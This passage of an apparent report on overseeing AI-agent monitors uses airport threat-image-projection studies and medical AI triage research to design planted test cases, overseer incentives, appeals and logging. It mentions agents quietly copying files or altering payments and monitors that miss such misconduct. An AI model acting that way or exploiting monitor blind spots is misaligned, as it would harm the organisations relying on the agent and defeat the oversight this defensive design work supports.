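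Reviewers face a similar problem because most of the mismatches they receive are false alarms. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, warn that clinicians who have to sort through too many false positives may start to ignore a tool's recommendations (alert fatigue). They didn't test this, but the search experiments suggest one way it could happen, since a reviewer working through human-only flags, of which 1.3% are bad, is also searching for a rare target. These flags are already barely worth reviewing, so even a small loss of accuracy could make reviewing them not worthwhile. This is another reason to leave mild worries out of the queue.

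### Planting known cases

Airports deal with rare targets by creating artificial ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the officer checks the image again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

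Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets help, within narrow limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T or O among similar letters, with extra trials mixed in that always contained a target. In one experiment, the students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.7%, with no increase in false alarms. But in another, when every planted target was a T, the students got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often.

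The planted trials worked even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Feedback still improved accuracy overall. The planted trials made up 17–25% of all trials, whereas airports insert images into only 1–4% of bags. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, but performance data from airports are classified.

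Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce how often people miss rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planting cases is therefore a doubtful substitute for a second reader, though it may still be better than doing nothing.

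Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring overseers, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport. Officers who detected more of them also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 images, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than one in ten.

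"Reasonably reliable" here means a reliability of 0.7, so that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. They confirmed that reliability grows according to a standard formula:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

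Here k is how many times longer the test becomes. The formula gives about 170 images for a reliability of 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. An overseer who glances at 200 cases a day, of which 2% are planted, would see 100 planted cases in five weeks but would take almost five months to see 390.

Planted cases also have to look real. Officers in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) judged that 34% of inserted images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on detection seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that officers would miss 12.8% of inserted threats instead of 11.7% if no threat sat at an unnatural angle to the rest of the bag.

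An organisation that oversees AI agents could plant records of misconduct that it knows the monitor misses, which the overseer should flag alone. It could also plant harmless records that it knows the monitor flags, to see whether the overseer just agrees. The software should reveal these cases before they reach the review queue, so that they don't use up review slots. Becker and colleagues' results suggest varying the cases widely, because an overseer who has practised on stolen passwords may get no better at noticing altered payments. For the same reason, a high score on planted cases can't replace the random audit, which can find kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

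### Incentives to agree

An overseer who has to write a report for every mismatch will soon notice that agreeing with the monitor is less work. Being blamed for false alarms also discourages her from disagreeing. When 1.3% of the cases that only she flags are actually bad, she is wrong about 78 times for each time she is right, even though her flags are still barely worth reviewing. A manager who judged her by the share of her flags that reviewers confirmed would teach her to stop flagging.

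The evidence on incentives is mostly indirect. The lung-clot radiologists rejected fewer of their tool's findings over time, possibly partly because they feared lawsuits. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, but target frequency affected performance more than reward did. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise officers based on how many inserted images they detect. When the system inserts only threats into real bags, this score doesn't measure false alarms, so officers get no credit for correctly clearing a bag.

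Incentives for overseers should reflect the organisation's costs. In the example, the overseer would gain 200 points for each confirmed case and lose 2 for each review she requested, so flagging would be worthwhile for her exactly when it is worthwhile for the organisation. When bad cases are very rare, her score would depend mostly on luck and would be a poor basis for her salary. It's simpler to make flagging take one click, leave the paperwork to the reviewer, and tell overseers that most of their flags should turn out to be false alarms.

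### Other ways to choose cases

All of this assumes that the overseer has time to glance at every case. If she doesn't, a model could predict which cases she would dispute. Sanchez and colleagues studied chest X-rays from 9,775 patients, which radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital had read with an AI tool called DrAid. The radiologist's report differed from the tool's output on any given finding, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, in an average of 6.5% of cases. The average is low partly because most findings are rare. The report and the tool differed on whether the X-ray showed anything at all in 26.6% of cases.

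In the proposed system, a radiologist would have to answer yes or no for each serious finding that the model predicted would be disputed. If the tool reported a finding and the model predicted that the radiologist would accept it, the finding would go into the report automatically. If the radiologist overruled a trustworthy-looking prediction about a serious finding, a second reader would judge only whether the patient had that condition, without knowing the radiologist's or the tool's answer.

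Sanchez and colleagues expect this to reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%, but that figure comes from a simulation. They had no model to predict disagreement, so they used random predictions, weighted to catch 80% of disputes and wrongly predict a dispute in 3% of the other cases. They also assumed how much effort each step would take. If that 3% were 10%, the work would increase by 12%.

A predicted mismatch is also an imperfect substitute for a real one. One radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays, with the tool's findings on the screen. A model trained on these records would learn when that radiologist openly overruled the tool, but not when they had doubts and deferred to it. It also couldn't predict a disagreement based on something only the overseer knows, such as that a patient who is quiet today was joking yesterday.

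Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, propose predicting errors instead of disputes. They used photographs of the retina that doctors examine for eye damage from diabetes, and trained one model to predict where doctors would err and another to predict where the diagnostic algorithm would. Each photograph then gets a score:

triage score = doctors' expected error − algorithm's expected error

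Photographs with the highest scores go to the algorithm alone, and doctors divide their time among the rest. If doctors have time for one reading per photograph and the algorithm takes 60% of the photographs, each remaining photograph can have an average of 2.5 readings.

Doctors working alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of photographs, while doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5%. Some of the gain came from assigning photographs to whichever was better at them, and some from giving the difficult ones to several doctors.

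This uses human time far more efficiently than having people glance at every case, and an organisation could likewise give its hardest mismatches to two or three reviewers. But the error models need many cases with known answers, which exist for eye disease but mostly don't for AI misconduct. In the deception experiments described earlier, the AI's confidence didn't predict its mistakes, so triage based on it would have sent people the wrong cases.

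Letting the algorithm decide and involving a person only if someone objects takes the least reviewer time. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue for this approach in medicine, using the courts as a model. The person affected may know something the algorithm doesn't, and a series of appeals can reveal a fault that no single case would. They suggest several ways to control the number of appeals, including a flat fee, penalties for frivolous appeals, and letting reviewers choose which to hear. They also suggest free assistance for those who need it, because these measures could deter people with good cases. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing such designs.

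Appeals work well for false alarms, because an employee whose agent the monitor has halted will probably complain. They are much less useful for misses, because when the monitor wrongly clears an agent that is quietly copying files, the victim doesn't know and the agent has no reason to object. An organisation could therefore let appeals handle some of the false alarms and save its reviewers for mismatches and audits.

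### What to log for each case

Most of the calculations in this section need information that is easy to record at the time and hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The monitor's score, version and threshold | Ranks monitor-only flags and shows when an update has changed them |
| The overseer's first verdict, strength of worry and time spent, before she sees the score | Identifies true mismatches and hurried verdicts |
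| Her later verdict, and whether she opened the monitor's evidence | Measures deference |
| The chance that the case had of being selected for review | Allows audits to be scaled up to all cases |
| What the reviewer saw, decided and spent in time | Measures the cost of reviews and how far earlier verdicts could have influenced them |
| The eventual outcome, its severity, and how anyone established it | Gives catch rates and the harm avoided |
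| Any action taken before the outcome was known | Shows where a flag may have caused or prevented the outcome |
| Whether the case was planted | Keeps test cases out of the real figures |
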